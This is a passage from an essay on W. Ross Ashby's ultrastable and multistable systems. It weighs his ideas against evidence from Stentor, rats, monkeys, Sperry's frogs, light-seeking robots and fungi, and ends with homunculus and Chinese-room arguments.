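These corrections do not affect the argument, because half an hour is as practical as 8 minutes and T₁ is longer than either by nearly 300 orders of magnitude. The choice of p = ½ does not matter much either. If each variable had a 90% chance of settling in a given second, T₁ would still be about 2 × 10³⁶ centuries. The difference becomes modest only when p is very close to 1. At p = 0.99, T₁ is about six and a half hours and T₂ about 17 minutes.

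In the second edition (1960), Ashby gave "The Fully-joined System" and "Temporary Independence" a chapter each. He also rejected an assumption he found in much physiological writing, that a nervous system will work well if it has enough cross-connections.

Ashby illustrates this with the last digits of car number-plates. Someone who wants ten consecutive cars to show 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 would wait for about ten billion cars. Someone who waits for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, ignoring the cars in between, needs about 100 (the book has "about fifty"). If the digits may come in any order, about 29 cars are enough. Crystals grow in a similar way. A visible crystal would never form if its billions of molecules all had to reach the right positions at once, but a molecule that reaches the right position by chance can stay there whatever the others are doing.

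The saving comes entirely from keeping partial successes. The formula for T₂ holds only if a variable that has settled stays settled while the others search. In a homeostat it would not stay settled, because every unit disturbs every other.

### Connections that come and go

One could keep partial successes by dividing the machine into separate parts, each a small ultrastable system. Ashby cites an experiment in which Parker fed a sea anemone on one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side accepted only the meat. When Parker moved to the other side, the animal accepted both again until that side had learned too. An animal like this can be half adapted, and what one side learns does not disturb the other.

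Separate parts cannot co-ordinate, however. If the tongue and the jaws each settled without regard to the other, the animal would bite its tongue. Ashby therefore looked for connections that are present at some times and absent at others. He called a variable a "part-function" if it stays constant for some periods and varies during others. The pressure on a car's brake pedal during a journey is an example. While a variable is constant it passes on no changes, so it separates the parts on either side of it. Ashby called a set of such variables a "wall of constancies". Cutting the spinal cord separates its lower part from the brain, and freezing or anaesthetising a short segment has the same effect while it lasts. Nerve cells that respond only above some threshold would form temporary walls, which would open when the stimulus became strong enough.

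Ashby called a system multistable if it consists of many ultrastable systems joined through part-functions. Each subsystem changes its own settings, and only when its own variables reach a critical state. If an average of k of the N variables are active at a time, the whole should be about as hard to stabilise as a fully connected system of k variables. If the thousand variables in his example settle in groups of ten, each group takes 2¹⁰ seconds, or about 17 minutes, and a hundred groups in succession take a little over a day.

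No part of the system has to choose this quicker route. For example, an environment of eight variables could stabilise either as two groups of four or all together. If each variable has an even chance of becoming stable, a random change of setting stabilises a particular group of four once in 16 trials on average, and all eight once in 256. One group will therefore almost certainly settle first, leaving only the other four variables to stabilise. Ashby compared this to a chemical reaction that could in principle occur when thirteen molecules collide at once, but in practice goes through a series of smaller collisions because they happen much sooner.

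He tried a small version on the homeostat. He put bars across the troughs of units 2 and 3 so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its magnet was above the centre line, and with unit 3 when it was below. The first new position of unit 1's uniselector was stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3, and the second was stable with unit 3 but not with unit 2. The third also failed, and the fourth was stable with both.

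The experiment shows that a system can still find a joint solution when its connections are interrupted. It also shows the homeostat's old fault, since unit 1 lost its fit with unit 2 while finding one with unit 3. Ashby worked out that an earlier adaptation is safe only if a wall of constancies separates its variables from every setting that changes later. The experiment had no such wall, because both fits depended on the same uniselector.

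Later adaptations can also build on earlier ones. Suppose a young dog has learned to avoid obstacles and must now learn to chase rabbits through a wood. If the settings for avoiding obstacles can no longer change, they are part of the surroundings to which the dog's feeding behaviour must adapt. Any way of chasing that conflicts with them fails and disappears. This requires old settings to become fixed. As evidence that this happens, Ashby cited Duncan, who gave rats an electric shock to the brain after they had run through a maze. A shock within about half an hour seemed to erase the memory, but a later one did not.

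Some tasks can be learned only in a certain order. Wolfe and Cowles taught chimpanzees to exchange tokens for fruit. The animals would then learn to open boxes to get tokens, but only if they had first learned the exchange well. A falconer calls a bird to the lure from a few yards, then from thirty, and eventually from a thousand. In both cases, a person who understood the task arranged the stages. Where nobody does this, an animal depends on its environment being divided into steps it can take one at a time. Ashby accepted that some environments would be too complex to adapt to.

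### Whether new learning would upset the old

In a brain whose subsystems share variables, one habit may interfere with another. In one of Ashby's examples, a kitten has learned to go right up to its mother when it is cold and right up to red meat when it is hungry. If it is both cold and hungry when it sees a fire, the two habits may combine to take it into the flames. Ashby answered that the harm itself changes the settings, which breaks up the bad combination. But the same change may damage other habits that depend on those settings.

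People do suffer from this kind of interference. Müller and Pilzecker found that subjects who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who spent the time learning something else recalled 26 per cent. But Skinner's pigeons pecked promptly at a pattern they had not seen for four years. Brains evidently lose some of what they learn but keep a great deal, so Ashby needed a reason to think that a multistable system would not lose nearly everything.

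Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof. His main argument was an analogy with natural selection, which has co-ordinated animals' reflexes by removing animals whose reflexes combined badly and replacing them with random variants. A multistable brain does the same with its settings, and he thought it would have enough opportunities to succeed. For example, an adult who puts the cap on a fountain pen without damaging the nib has already put fingers into rings, buttons through buttonholes and keys into locks many times.

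The analogy is imperfect because natural selection tests many animals at once, and the death of one leaves the genes of the others intact. A brain has a single set of settings, so each trial alters the only copy. Ashby's rule was also to change the step-functions "responsible" for the harm, but these are hard to identify. In a multistable system, the settings change in the subsystem that reached a critical state, but the fault may lie elsewhere. If the kitten walks into the fire because it is hungry, the burn may alter the settings for walking. Ashby came to think that a system needs several essential variables to accumulate adaptations. Having several gives a better idea of where the trouble is, but still does not identify its cause.

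Ashby (1956) recorded in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* what he considered a better proof than the one in the book that temporary walls are necessary. If a brain keeps an old adaptation while acquiring a new one, the settings that change must have no effect on the old behaviour. If the brain also has no permanently separate parts, whatever blocks their effect must be temporary. This proves only that the walls are necessary, and Ashby hoped to test with a machine whether they are enough.

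### DAMS and the limits of connection

Ashby built the machine, called DAMS (Dispersive and Multistable System), in the early 1950s from electronic valves and neon lamps. The lamps supplied the thresholds because they conduct only above a certain voltage. "Dispersive" means that different stimuli activate different sets of variables.

DAMS never became a public demonstration as the homeostat had. Ashby concluded that it was too small to show multistability. If he was right, its failure does not count against the theory, but the theory still lacks the experimental support he had hoped to give it.

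Ashby began collecting ideas for a second version in about 1956, listing them in *Other Index 4½* under headings such as "Relays can do everything" and "My artificial brain must concentrate on selection". In one note, he wrote that a machine can "study a move ahead" if its own "provisional" output affects it. Such a machine would respond to a possible action before taking it, which is the beginning of an inner search. Neither the homeostat nor the book's multistable system has an inner search. The last note in Ashby's list is "Why not a new model for demonstration?"

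Calculation was an easier way to study how many connections a large system can have. For the book, Ashby had drawn sets of connections from a table of random numbers and tested each set for stability. The work grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables. He conceded that his results "prove little", but they suggested that large random systems are rarely stable.

He returned to the problem with Gardner in 1970, this time using a computer. Their paper, which Conant (1981) reprinted in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, concerns random linear systems in which each variable would be stable alone. They called the proportion of possible connections that are present "connectance". Gardner and Ashby found that sparsely connected systems were usually stable and densely connected ones usually were not. The change between the two became more abrupt as the number of variables increased. They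 expected a very large system to remain stable up to a critical connectance and then suddenly become unstable.

Robert May gave a formula for this in 1972. Suppose each of n variables returns to rest at a rate d when left alone, a fraction C of the connections between them are present, and their strengths are random with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. A large system of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

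s√(nC) < d

and almost certain to be unstable if the left side is greater. For strengths spread evenly between −1 and +1, s² is ⅓. If d is 1, then nC must be less than 3. Each variable can therefore receive direct effects from about three others on average, whether the system has a hundred variables or a million.

This agrees well with Ashby's view that a large brain cannot be fully joined, but only when the connections are random. A system with carefully chosen connections can be stable at any density. The results also don't show whether a multistable system would find good settings, because the systems studied have fixed connections and don't search for better ones.

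### Whether random search is learning

Ashby presented the homeostat at a 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings in New York where scientists from many fields discussed feedback and communication. The engineer Julian Bigelow asked how finding an equilibrium at random could be compared to learning. Ashby replied that he did not think it mattered and that Bigelow's opinion was as good as his own.

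Ashby's reply is consistent with his method, though it sounds evasive. He had described the machine's behavior in terms of fields and critical states, and the word "learning" would have added nothing to the description. But Bigelow had a good case. A rat that knows a maze does better in it than a rat that has never seen it, whereas the homeostat, by Ashby's own account, does no better the second time.

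A multistable system would meet part of the objection, because it could keep its old settings and build on them. But it would choose its ten-thousandth trial as blindly as its first, whereas a person who has solved many puzzles has usually learned something about where to look for the next solution.

### Intelligence as selection

Ashby also spoke about a mechanical chess-player at the 1952 conference, and published *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* the same year. Chess programs that beat their programmers have long since settled the question in the title. Ashby was asking more generally whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Some people had thought this obviously impossible, and concluded from the design in living things that God must have made them.

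He answered that a designer can supply a source of random variation and a test. The machine tries random ways of playing and keeps those that win. Its designer has to know what counts as a win, but not which ways of playing produce one. Natural selection works the same way, and has produced animals that nobody knew how to design.

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended this to problem-solving in general. He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting appropriately. Someone who does well on an intelligence test, for example, selects the right answers from all the possible ones. The amount of selection can be measured, since picking one item out of N takes log₂N yes-or-no decisions. Ashby concluded that people could amplify their intelligence much as they amplify their physical power, by using a small effort to control a much larger process. Someone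 who wants a better economy could set limits for unemployment, violent crime and family income, and build a system that comes to rest only when it has met them all.

Suppose a person makes twenty yes-or-no decisions in specifying a test that only one in 2⁴⁰ designs will pass. A machine that finds this design has made a selection worth forty decisions, twice as many as the person made. At a million random trials a second, the search would take about 13 days. If only one design in 2¹⁰⁰ would pass, it would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. The amplifier therefore has the same difficulty as the large homeostat, and can solve hard problems only if it can keep partial successes.

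The homeostat tells good from bad with a relay that closes when a current becomes too strong, so Ashby has not merely moved the intelligence into the test. In chess, too, a beginner who plays badly can still recognise checkmate. Recognising a success is often much easier than producing one, so an explanation that assumes the first ability and derives the second is not circular.

The objection is more convincing for the economy. Officials could easily check the three limits, but somebody had to decide that those limits capture what makes an economy good. An economy could meet all three and still be one nobody wanted to live in. Choosing the test requires understanding the task, and in this example that understanding comes from the designer.

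Partial successes make the objection harder to answer, because the system needs a way to detect them. If a combination lock has ten dials of ten digits each and gives no sign until every dial is right, a thief who tries the combinations in turn will need about five billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, the average falls to about 55. The click involves no understanding of locks, but it gives the thief information that a better lock would not give.

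Chess has no such click, because a win after forty moves does not show which of the moves were good. To improve quickly, a player needs a way to judge positions before the game is over. A reliable way of judging them would contain much of what a good player knows. If a designer supplied it, some of the intelligence came from the designer. But an earlier process of selection could also have produced it, by keeping the ways of judging that led to more wins. That process needs a test too, but the test can be as simple as checkmate, so the explanation does not have to end with an intelligent judge.

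## Animals and robots that face reversed connections

A compound microscope reverses its image, so a student who sees the specimen too far to the right has to push the slide further to the right to centre it. Beginners fumble at this even if they know what the lenses do, but find it easy after a few days. Ashby used the example to show that people are not born with a mechanism for the reversed relation. The example resembles his experiments on the homeostat, in which he reversed one connection and the machine changed other connections until it was stable again.

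The resemblance does not show that the student's nervous system works like the homeostat. The student might have reasoned out the correction, or each error might have adjusted the movement slightly in the right direction, which takes more information than the homeostat's switching uses. The same doubt applies to every animal Ashby offered as an example.

### A cell that tries one response after another

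*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in water and is just visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself by its narrow end and draws in food by beating the tiny hairs (cilia) around its mouth. Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings directed a stream of carmine, a powdered red dye, at one. At first the cell carried on as usual. Then it bent to one side, often more than once. When the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beat of its cilia, which threw them off. When more still came, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute.

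When the cell came out and met the carmine again, it contracted at once instead of bending. It did this repeatedly for ten or fifteen minutes and then began to stay in the tube a little longer each time. In the end it contracted so violently that its foot came loose, and it swam away to build a tube elsewhere.

Jennings concluded that an injury makes an organism keep changing its behaviour until some change brings relief. Ashby agreed but noted that Jennings gave no physical reason why the good response should last. Ultrastability provides a reason. If the organism's step-functions change whenever it is irritated, a response that leaves the irritation in place cannot last.

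Ashby's mechanism also helps with an old disagreement between Jennings and his contemporary Jacques Loeb. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* describes how Loeb explained the movements of such organisms as tropisms, reactions to a force such as light that acts more strongly on one side. Ashby's mechanism can explain why a cell responds to the same stimulus in different ways, which a fixed tropism cannot, and it is still purely physical, as Loeb wanted.

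For decades many specialists did not believe Jennings's account. Reynierse and Walsh tried to reproduce it in the 1960s and failed, but they had been unable to obtain his species, *Stentor roeseli*. They used *Stentor coeruleus* instead, which prefers to swim and soon did so when the carmine arrived. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) filmed *S. roeseli* in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*. Carmine rarely provoked avoidance in their experiments either, so they switched to pulses of plastic beads in a poisonous solution of sodium azide.

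Few of their cells went through the whole series, but the order was clear. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered the beat of their cilia. In 40 of the 44 cases where a cell both contracted and showed a milder response, the milder response came first. A random order would give about 22.

This order sets *Stentor* apart from the homeostat. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, each trial merely differs from the last, whereas *Stentor* tends to try mild responses before drastic ones, which saves energy. Suppose bending uses one unit of energy and works half the time, while leaving the tube uses fifty units and always works. A cell that bends first uses 26 units on average, and a cell that picks its first response at random uses 38. Natural selection would favour the first cell, so the cell needs no judgement to try its responses in a sensible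 order.

The choice between contracting again and leaving may be random. Dexter and colleagues found that the proportion of cells still attached after *k* contractions was close to

(1 − p)ᵏ

with p = 0.50, as if each cell tossed a fair coin after every contraction. Such a cell would not need to count or remember its contractions. The formula probably describes the group better than it describes each cell, however. One cell contracted twenty times after a single pulse without detaching, and a fair coin would produce that about once in a million attempts. Some cells seem much readier to leave than others.

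More seriously, the stimulus may have changed during the experiment. Ashby's argument for step-functions requires the same conditions to produce different behaviour at different times. Jennings believed his conditions were constant, but Dexter and colleagues could not rule out a build-up of azide over several pulses. A cell that bends at a low dose and contracts at a high one would show the same order of responses without trying out alternatives. In one rare case, the same pulse reached two cells and they behaved differently, which suggests the stimulus alone does not determine the response.

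Trial and error is still the most natural explanation of *Stentor*'s escape, provided the trials come from a short inherited list. Nobody has yet identified the step-functions. Dexter and colleagues suggest that the most likely place to find them is the cell's electrically excitable membrane and the skeleton beneath it. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* says that the mechanisms of such behaviour in cells generally remain unclear.

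### A pedal that stops the shocks

Mowrer put a rat into a box whose metal floor gave it electric shocks until it pressed a pedal. At first the rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the floor, and eventually it pressed the pedal by accident. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal when the shocks began.

Ashby described these events as a loop. The motor area of the brain moves the rat's body, the body may press the pedal, the pedal controls the current, and the current excites the skin. The skin excites the sensory areas of the brain, which act on the motor area. The apparatus and the rat's anatomy fix every link except the one from the sensory areas to the motor area. Ashby supposed that strong excitation changes this link repeatedly, until a shock leads to a movement that stops the shock. The link then suits the wiring of the pedal, although no nerve connects them. If Mowrer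 had built the box so that standing in a corner stopped the current, the rat would have learned to stand in the corner by the same process.

Culler and his colleagues sounded a tone and gave a dog a shock to the leg, whatever the dog did. After a few sessions, the tone alone made the dog struggle with its whole body and pull back its leg. They then changed the rule so that the shock followed the tone unless the dog raised its foot. The struggling quickly narrowed to a precise bend of the leg. The tone and the shock were the same as before, so the change came from the dog's behaviour now affecting whether the shock came.

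These experiments show that the consequences of behaviour shape it, but they are weaker evidence that the animal changes its settings blindly. If the rat's first press of the pedal came from a new setting that worked, the rat should have kept that setting and pressed the pedal promptly on the second trial. Mowrer's rat took about ten trials. Ashby's theory can allow for this, because a setting that leads to the pedal from one corner of the box may fail from another, and later shocks would remove it. But the result fits equally well with a process that strengthens a movement a little each time it succeeds.

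Recording how long each rat took to reach the pedal would help to decide between these accounts, because the times should drop suddenly if the rat learns by a change of setting and fall smoothly if it learns by gradual strengthening. Blocking the rat's usual path would be another test. A rat that had learned only a fixed sequence of movements would get stuck, while one that had learned where the pedal was could go round the obstacle. Ashby showed that an automatic system could behave as this rat did, but he did not show that the rat had no map of the box and no expectation of what the pedal would do.

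### Monkeys that recovered and rats that did not

Surgery allows a more direct test, because a surgeon can reverse a connection inside an animal, as Ashby did in the homeostat. Marina detached the two muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball inwards and outwards and reattached each in the other's place. After the wound healed, to his surprise, the two eyes still moved together. Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them crosswise. After the nerves regrew, the arm's movements were grossly disordered at first, but the monkey eventually got about almost normally.

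Ashby argued that such an operation presents the brain with the same kind of problem as a change in its surroundings. Suppose a monkey gets food by pulling a lever. Its cerebral cortex would have to reverse its signals if a surgeon crossed the muscles of the monkey's arm, or if someone rebuilt the box so that the lever had to be pushed. In this respect, the spinal cord, muscles and bones are as much a part of the cortex's environment as the lever is. An ultrastable cortex would adapt to either change if poor movement or double vision disturbed it enough to alter its settings.

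Neither case shows that the monkey recovered this way. According to Ashby, Marina found the eyes already co-ordinated after the wound had healed, so there is no record of failed settings before then. Sperry's monkey improved gradually, which looks more like error correction than a uniselector jumping to a new position.

Sperry's other experiments are harder to reconcile with Ashby's view. In 1940 he exchanged the muscles that bend and straighten the foot in rats, and the rats never regained normal use of the leg, however much they exercised it. They walked normally if he also crossed the nerves, because the two reversals cancelled out. After a connection in the homeostat was reversed, the machine made the second reversal itself, whereas in the rats the surgeon had to make it.

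Reversing the senses gave the same result. In *Brain Mechanisms in Behavior* (1957), Sperry described frogs whose optic nerves he had cut and rejoined to the wrong sides of the brain. When a fly passed on a frog's left, the frog struck to the right, and it kept doing so indefinitely. He also crossed sensory nerves between the hind feet of rats about four weeks old. A shock to the right foot made a rat withdraw its left foot, so the shock continued, and prolonged retraining did not correct the mistake. His colleague Nancy Miner rotated a flap of skin on tadpoles so that skin from the back lay on the belly and vice versa. As adults, the frogs scratched their bellies when tickled on the back.

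A frog that strikes at the wrong place catches nothing and starves. On Ashby's account, hunger should change the faulty connection, but it did not. He could fairly reply that the strike is a reflex, and that he had set reflexes aside at the start, but this makes the theory less general. Inheritance seems to determine which of an animal's connections can change under stress and which cannot.

Sperry also had an answer to Ashby's argument about the shortage of genes. He proposed that the retina develops two chemical gradients, one from front to back and one from top to bottom, which give each point a kind of latitude and longitude. Each nerve fibre carries the chemical label of its starting point and connects to brain cells with a matching label. If each gradient had 160 distinguishable levels, the two together would provide 25,600 labels, enough for the roughly 25,000 fibres in the optic nerve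 of frogs and similar animals. A few inherited rules could therefore specify thousands of connections exactly, without trial and error.

Ashby had said in his preface that an adaptive system must be put together largely at random. According to Sperry, the view that experience gradually organises a random network had given way to one of precise, inherited circuits. He thought learning was probably confined to the highest centres, above all the cerebral cortex. That might explain why the monkeys did better than the rats, since they have much more cortex, but rats have a cortex too and still failed to adjust. Later researchers found some readjustment in rats whose muscles had been moved early in life, so the ability may depend on age as well as species.

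Trial and error could therefore still explain the monkeys' recovery. The frogs and the adult rats show that an animal can be well adapted to its normal surroundings yet unable to correct a single reversed connection.

### Robots that look for a light

A robot's mechanism is known because somebody built it. Di Paolo (2000) designed simulated robots that steered towards a light using a network of artificial neurons, and then swapped their left and right sensors. The robots turned away from the light at first, but eventually began to approach it again.

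The essential variables in these robots were the activity levels of the individual neurons. When a neuron became too active or not active enough, its connections changed until its activity returned to the normal range. Di Paolo produced the robots by artificial evolution, in which a computer varies a set of designs over many generations and keeps the better ones. He selected them for approaching the light with normal sensors and for keeping their internal connections steady, but never for recovering from swapped sensors.

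Neurons can be moderately active in the dark, so a robot's neurons could in principle settle down while it drove steadily away from a light. The two selection criteria suggest why they don't. Evolution favoured any robot whose neurons stayed within their limits while the robot approached the light. In such a robot, moving away produces unfamiliar signals that push some neurons out of range, and the connections then change until the signals become familiar again. The robot can recover without any neuron detecting that it is going the wrong way, because evolution linked stable neural activity to successful steering.

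This is a real case of ultrastability. It is less certain that the changes are as blind as the homeostat's, because each neuron adjusts its own connections by a local rule, and that rule may favour changes in a useful direction.

Ashby imagined a homeostat on wheels that would seek out bright places. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes one that Battle built. Each of its two wheels is driven by a motor controlled by its own homeostat unit, and four photocells measure the direction and brightness of a lamp. The two units are not connected inside the robot, so one wheel can affect the other only by turning the robot, which changes the light that reaches the photocells.

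Every three seconds, the robot checks whether the light is too dim or a motor is stuck at full speed. If so, it picks new random weights for the connections from the photocells to the units. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted for a minute, or twenty checks.

In one successful setting, while the light was bright enough, the motors settled at speeds given by

0.7m₁ = 0.10s₁ − 0.72s₂

0.7m₂ = 0.34s₁ + 0.10s₂

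where m₁ and m₂ are the speeds of the left and right motors, from −1 for full reverse to 1 for full speed ahead, and s₁ and s₂ are the signals from the left and right photocells. With the lamp on the robot's right, s₁ might be −0.47 and s₂ 0.91. The left motor then runs at −1.0 and the right at −0.10. Both wheels turn backwards, the left ten times as fast as the right, so the robot reverses round the lamp in a circle. Each lap took about 6.7 seconds. Nothing in the four random weights describes a circle, and a designer would hardly have thought of driving backwards.

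Many of the other stable settings merely made the robot spin on the spot. This was the easiest way to satisfy its essential variables fully, because spinning kept the light level constant, but it was not what Battle had hoped to see. Di Paolo's robots had less freedom to do this because evolution had already eliminated designs that did not approach the light.

Battle's robot also had built-in routines that let it recover from mistakes. If it hit the lamp, it backed away for a second. If it strayed too far, it returned to a set distance and turned to a set direction. After either event it picked new weights. Random search found the circular path, but a designer who understood the dangers wrote the routines that gave the robot another try. An animal whose first settings took it over a cliff would not get another try.

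The two units were a deliberate choice. Battle (2014) had simulated a similar robot in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* and found that it took longer to reach equilibrium with more units and less time with fewer internal connections, as one would expect from Ashby's argument about large systems.

### Whether such systems are passive

A robot that spins on the spot until something disturbs it does not seem much like an animal. Stefano Franchi took this kind of objection further in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), arguing that Ashby's work leads to a picture of living things as passive, "sleeping" machines governed by outside influences. That picture would conflict with the view of Hans Jonas and Francisco Varela that organisms are autonomous, meaning roughly that they maintain themselves and follow their own norms.

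Egbert replied in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* that a living system has to work to keep its essential variables within their limits. He added that Ashby studied adaptation, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it. He concluded that Ashby's work neither supports nor contradicts modern theories of autonomy.

*Stentor* illustrates Egbert's first point. When the cell contracts into its tube, it escapes the carmine completely, but it also stops feeding. A cell that had 100 units of energy, used one a minute and died if its energy fell below 20 could rest for at most 80 minutes. It cannot stay in the tube permanently, because doing so drives another essential variable towards its limit. The homeostat's magnets, by contrast, can rest at the centre for as long as someone supplies the electricity.

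Whether an ultrastable system is passive depends on what its essential variables require. If Battle's robot could recharge its battery only by driving around the lamp, spinning on the spot would no longer be stable. Ashby made a similar point in his preface, where he said that a tendency towards stability would mean little in an inert system but leads to active self-preservation in one as active as the brain.

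Franchi's objection has more force when it concerns where the limits come from. A designer chose the angle at which the homeostat's relay closes, and the machine would have lost nothing with a different angle. A cell, however, has an energy limit because it falls apart if it runs out of energy. Ultrastability explains how a system can stay within its limits, but not why it has limits that matter to it. Explaining that would require describing how living things build and repair themselves, and the homeostat does not build or repair itself.

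### Adaptation in fungi

In *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, Kristina Šekrst proposes four criteria for minimal cognition, drawn partly from Ashby. The organism must use feedback to regulate its behaviour, keep its internal conditions within viable limits, change its behaviour because of past events, and be able to change over different timescales in ways that prepare it for the future. She argues that fungi meet all four, although a fungus is a network of branching threads with no central organ of control.

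One of Šekrst's examples is a wood-decaying fungus that grew out of a wooden block and reached a fresh piece of wood. Researchers then moved the original block to new soil, away from the fresh wood. When the fungus grew out of the block again, significantly more threads appeared on the side that had faced the fresh wood. Šekrst notes that this side may simply have carried more fragments capable of growth, and she knows of no independent replication.

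In another experiment, researchers warmed 19 species of soil fungi to 35 °C and later to 40 °C. Eight species grew better at 40 °C than fungi that had not first been warmed to 35 °C. In some fast-growing species, the benefit halved in about five or six hours. Other fungi keep such effects for longer. Mild drying helped *Penicillium chrysogenum* cope with severe drought up to seven days later, and yeast can pass on protection against stress for up to five generations.

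These results show that fungi keep useful traces of what has happened to them. Šekrst uses the term "ultrastable" for the way fungal networks reorganise themselves, but these results do not show that fungi are ultrastable. The warmed fungi made one kind of change, which was right from the start, so they had no failed settings to discard. Natural selection has presumably favoured fungi that respond to mild heat by preparing for worse heat. Human skin similarly tans in the sun, which protects it against later exposure without any trial and error.

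Fungal spores come closer to trial and error. A fungus can produce genetically identical spores that differ according to the conditions in which they formed, so at least some are likely to suit the place where they land. But selection happens among the spores, many of which die, and no single fungus tries one setting after another.

Reversing a connection could also be a test here. Researchers could grow a fungus where mild warmth was always followed by cold instead of greater heat, so that preparing for heat wasted energy or did harm. If the same fungus stopped preparing for heat and tried other responses until one helped, it would be acting like the homeostat. If it kept preparing for heat, it would be more like Sperry's frogs.

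## The little man in the head, the Chinese room and the lookup table

Hardly anyone would explain a fungus or a homeostat by putting a little man inside it. It is more tempting to do so with people, because someone who recognises a friend or finds a good chess move seems to rely on something inside that does the recognising or finding. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Does an explanation of intelligence have to end with an intelligent part? And can a system understand anything if none of its parts do? The answer to one does not settle the other, because parts that understand nothing might produce any behaviour while the whole still understood nothing.

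### Stopping the regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means thinking out what to do and then doing it. Thinking something out is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well always required earlier good thinking, that thinking would require still earlier good thinking, and nobody could ever start. A chess player who consults a maxim before each move first has to choose a maxim, and she can do that stupidly too.

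Positing a little man in the head leads to the same regress, but of agents instead of acts of thought. Anthony Kenny named this mistake the "homunculus fallacy" in 1971. People can commit it without mentioning little men, for example by asking how the brain sees the world the right way up when the image on the retina is upside down. This is a puzzle only if somebody inside is looking at the image.

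The regress depends on two assumptions. One is that an intelligent performance always needs an intelligent agent inside to produce it, which Ryle rejected. The other is that the inner agent needs the same abilities as the outer one, which Daniel Dennett rejected in *Brainstorms* (1978). Dennett argued that a psychologist may begin by dividing a person into several inner agents, provided that each can do less than the person. The psychologist then divides each of these into stupider ones, until the remaining agents have so little to do, such as answering yes or no, that a machine can replace them. The finished explanation no longer relies on the intelligence the psychologist assumed at the start.

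Each division achieves nothing unless it makes the job easier. For example, suppose we split a person who recognises faces into one agent that finds the face and another that knows whose face it is. The second agent still has most of the original problem.

### Recognising a face in small steps

Suppose a camera has to open a door for three residents, Anna, Ben and Clara. The image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness at one point. The first job is to find a face. Eyes are usually darker than the cheeks below them, so one agent adds up the numbers in a strip of the grid and subtracts the total from that of the strip below. If the difference is large enough, the agent passes the position on. Other agents make similar comparisons, for instance between the eyes and the brighter bridge of the nose. A position that passes all the tests counts as a face.

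The next agents measure it. They find the darkest point in each eye region, the bottom of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and divide each distance by the distance between the eyes, so that the result does not depend on how close the visitor stands. Suppose the length of the nose comes to 0.62 and the width of the mouth to 0.81. The last agent has a list with 0.60 and 0.85 for Anna, 0.71 and 0.78 for Ben, and 0.55 and 0.95 for Clara. It subtracts each pair of numbers from the visitor's, squares the differences and adds them. This gives 0.0020 for Anna, 0.0090 for Ben and 0.0245 for Clara. Anna's total is the smallest, and if it is also below a fixed limit, the door opens.

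The last agent doesn't need to know that its numbers come from faces, since the same arithmetic could be used to sort screws. The agent can also be divided further. A circuit can add two binary digits using one component that outputs a 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and another that outputs a 1 to carry if both are. Each component consists of a few transistors, and a transistor conducts when the voltage on its control terminal is high enough. The relay in the homeostat works in much the same way.

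A system that used only two measurements would mistake many people for one another. Practical systems use far more, most of them learned in training rather than chosen by a designer. The example still shows that an explanation can end in switches, with no step that relies on an agent that understands faces. The system does contain a list that models the residents and a step that chooses the closest match, so it has an intelligent part in two of the three senses, but not in the sense that involves understanding.

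How a person recognises Anna is a separate question that needs experiments to answer. Dennett's method also doesn't guarantee that every ability can be divided into simpler jobs. For example, no one trying to explain pain has a list of simpler jobs that plainly add up to hurting.

### Whether a brain can compare or decide

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would object to the way the last few paragraphs describe the agents. *Homunculi, the Mereological Fallacy and Crypto-Dualism* explains that they want neuroscience to stop applying to parts of an animal psychological words that make sense only of the whole animal. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Aristotle made a similar point when he said it was better to say that a man learns or thinks with his soul than that his soul learns or thinks. On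 this view, the sentence "the visual cortex decides that it is Anna" has no clear meaning. Making the agents stupider does not help, because a brain cell that responds to edges does not see them even slightly.

The objection has little force against the face recogniser, because we can describe all its steps without psychological words. We can replace "compares" with "subtracts", and "subtracts" with an account of voltages. The objection has more force against explanations that leave a psychological word unexplained. If a researcher reports that some region of the brain "chooses" between two actions, someone still has to explain what the choosing consists of.

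Bennett and Hacker's rule seems too strict, though, if it forbids giving an old word a new, exact meaning. Engineers call a circuit a comparator when its output is high if one voltage exceeds another, and nobody takes the name to mean that the circuit deliberates. Similarly, if "this cell represents an edge" means only that the cell fires faster when an edge lies at a certain angle, an experiment can show whether the statement is true. The mistake is to use the narrow meaning of "represents" when collecting evidence and the ordinary meaning when drawing the conclusion.

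Bennett and Hacker think that animals understand things but that no part of an animal does, so they accept that a whole can understand even if none of its parts do.

### The man in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) made the best-known argument against extending this to computers. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Most people say no when asked whether he ate it, although the story does not say so. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it held general information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it understood the stories.

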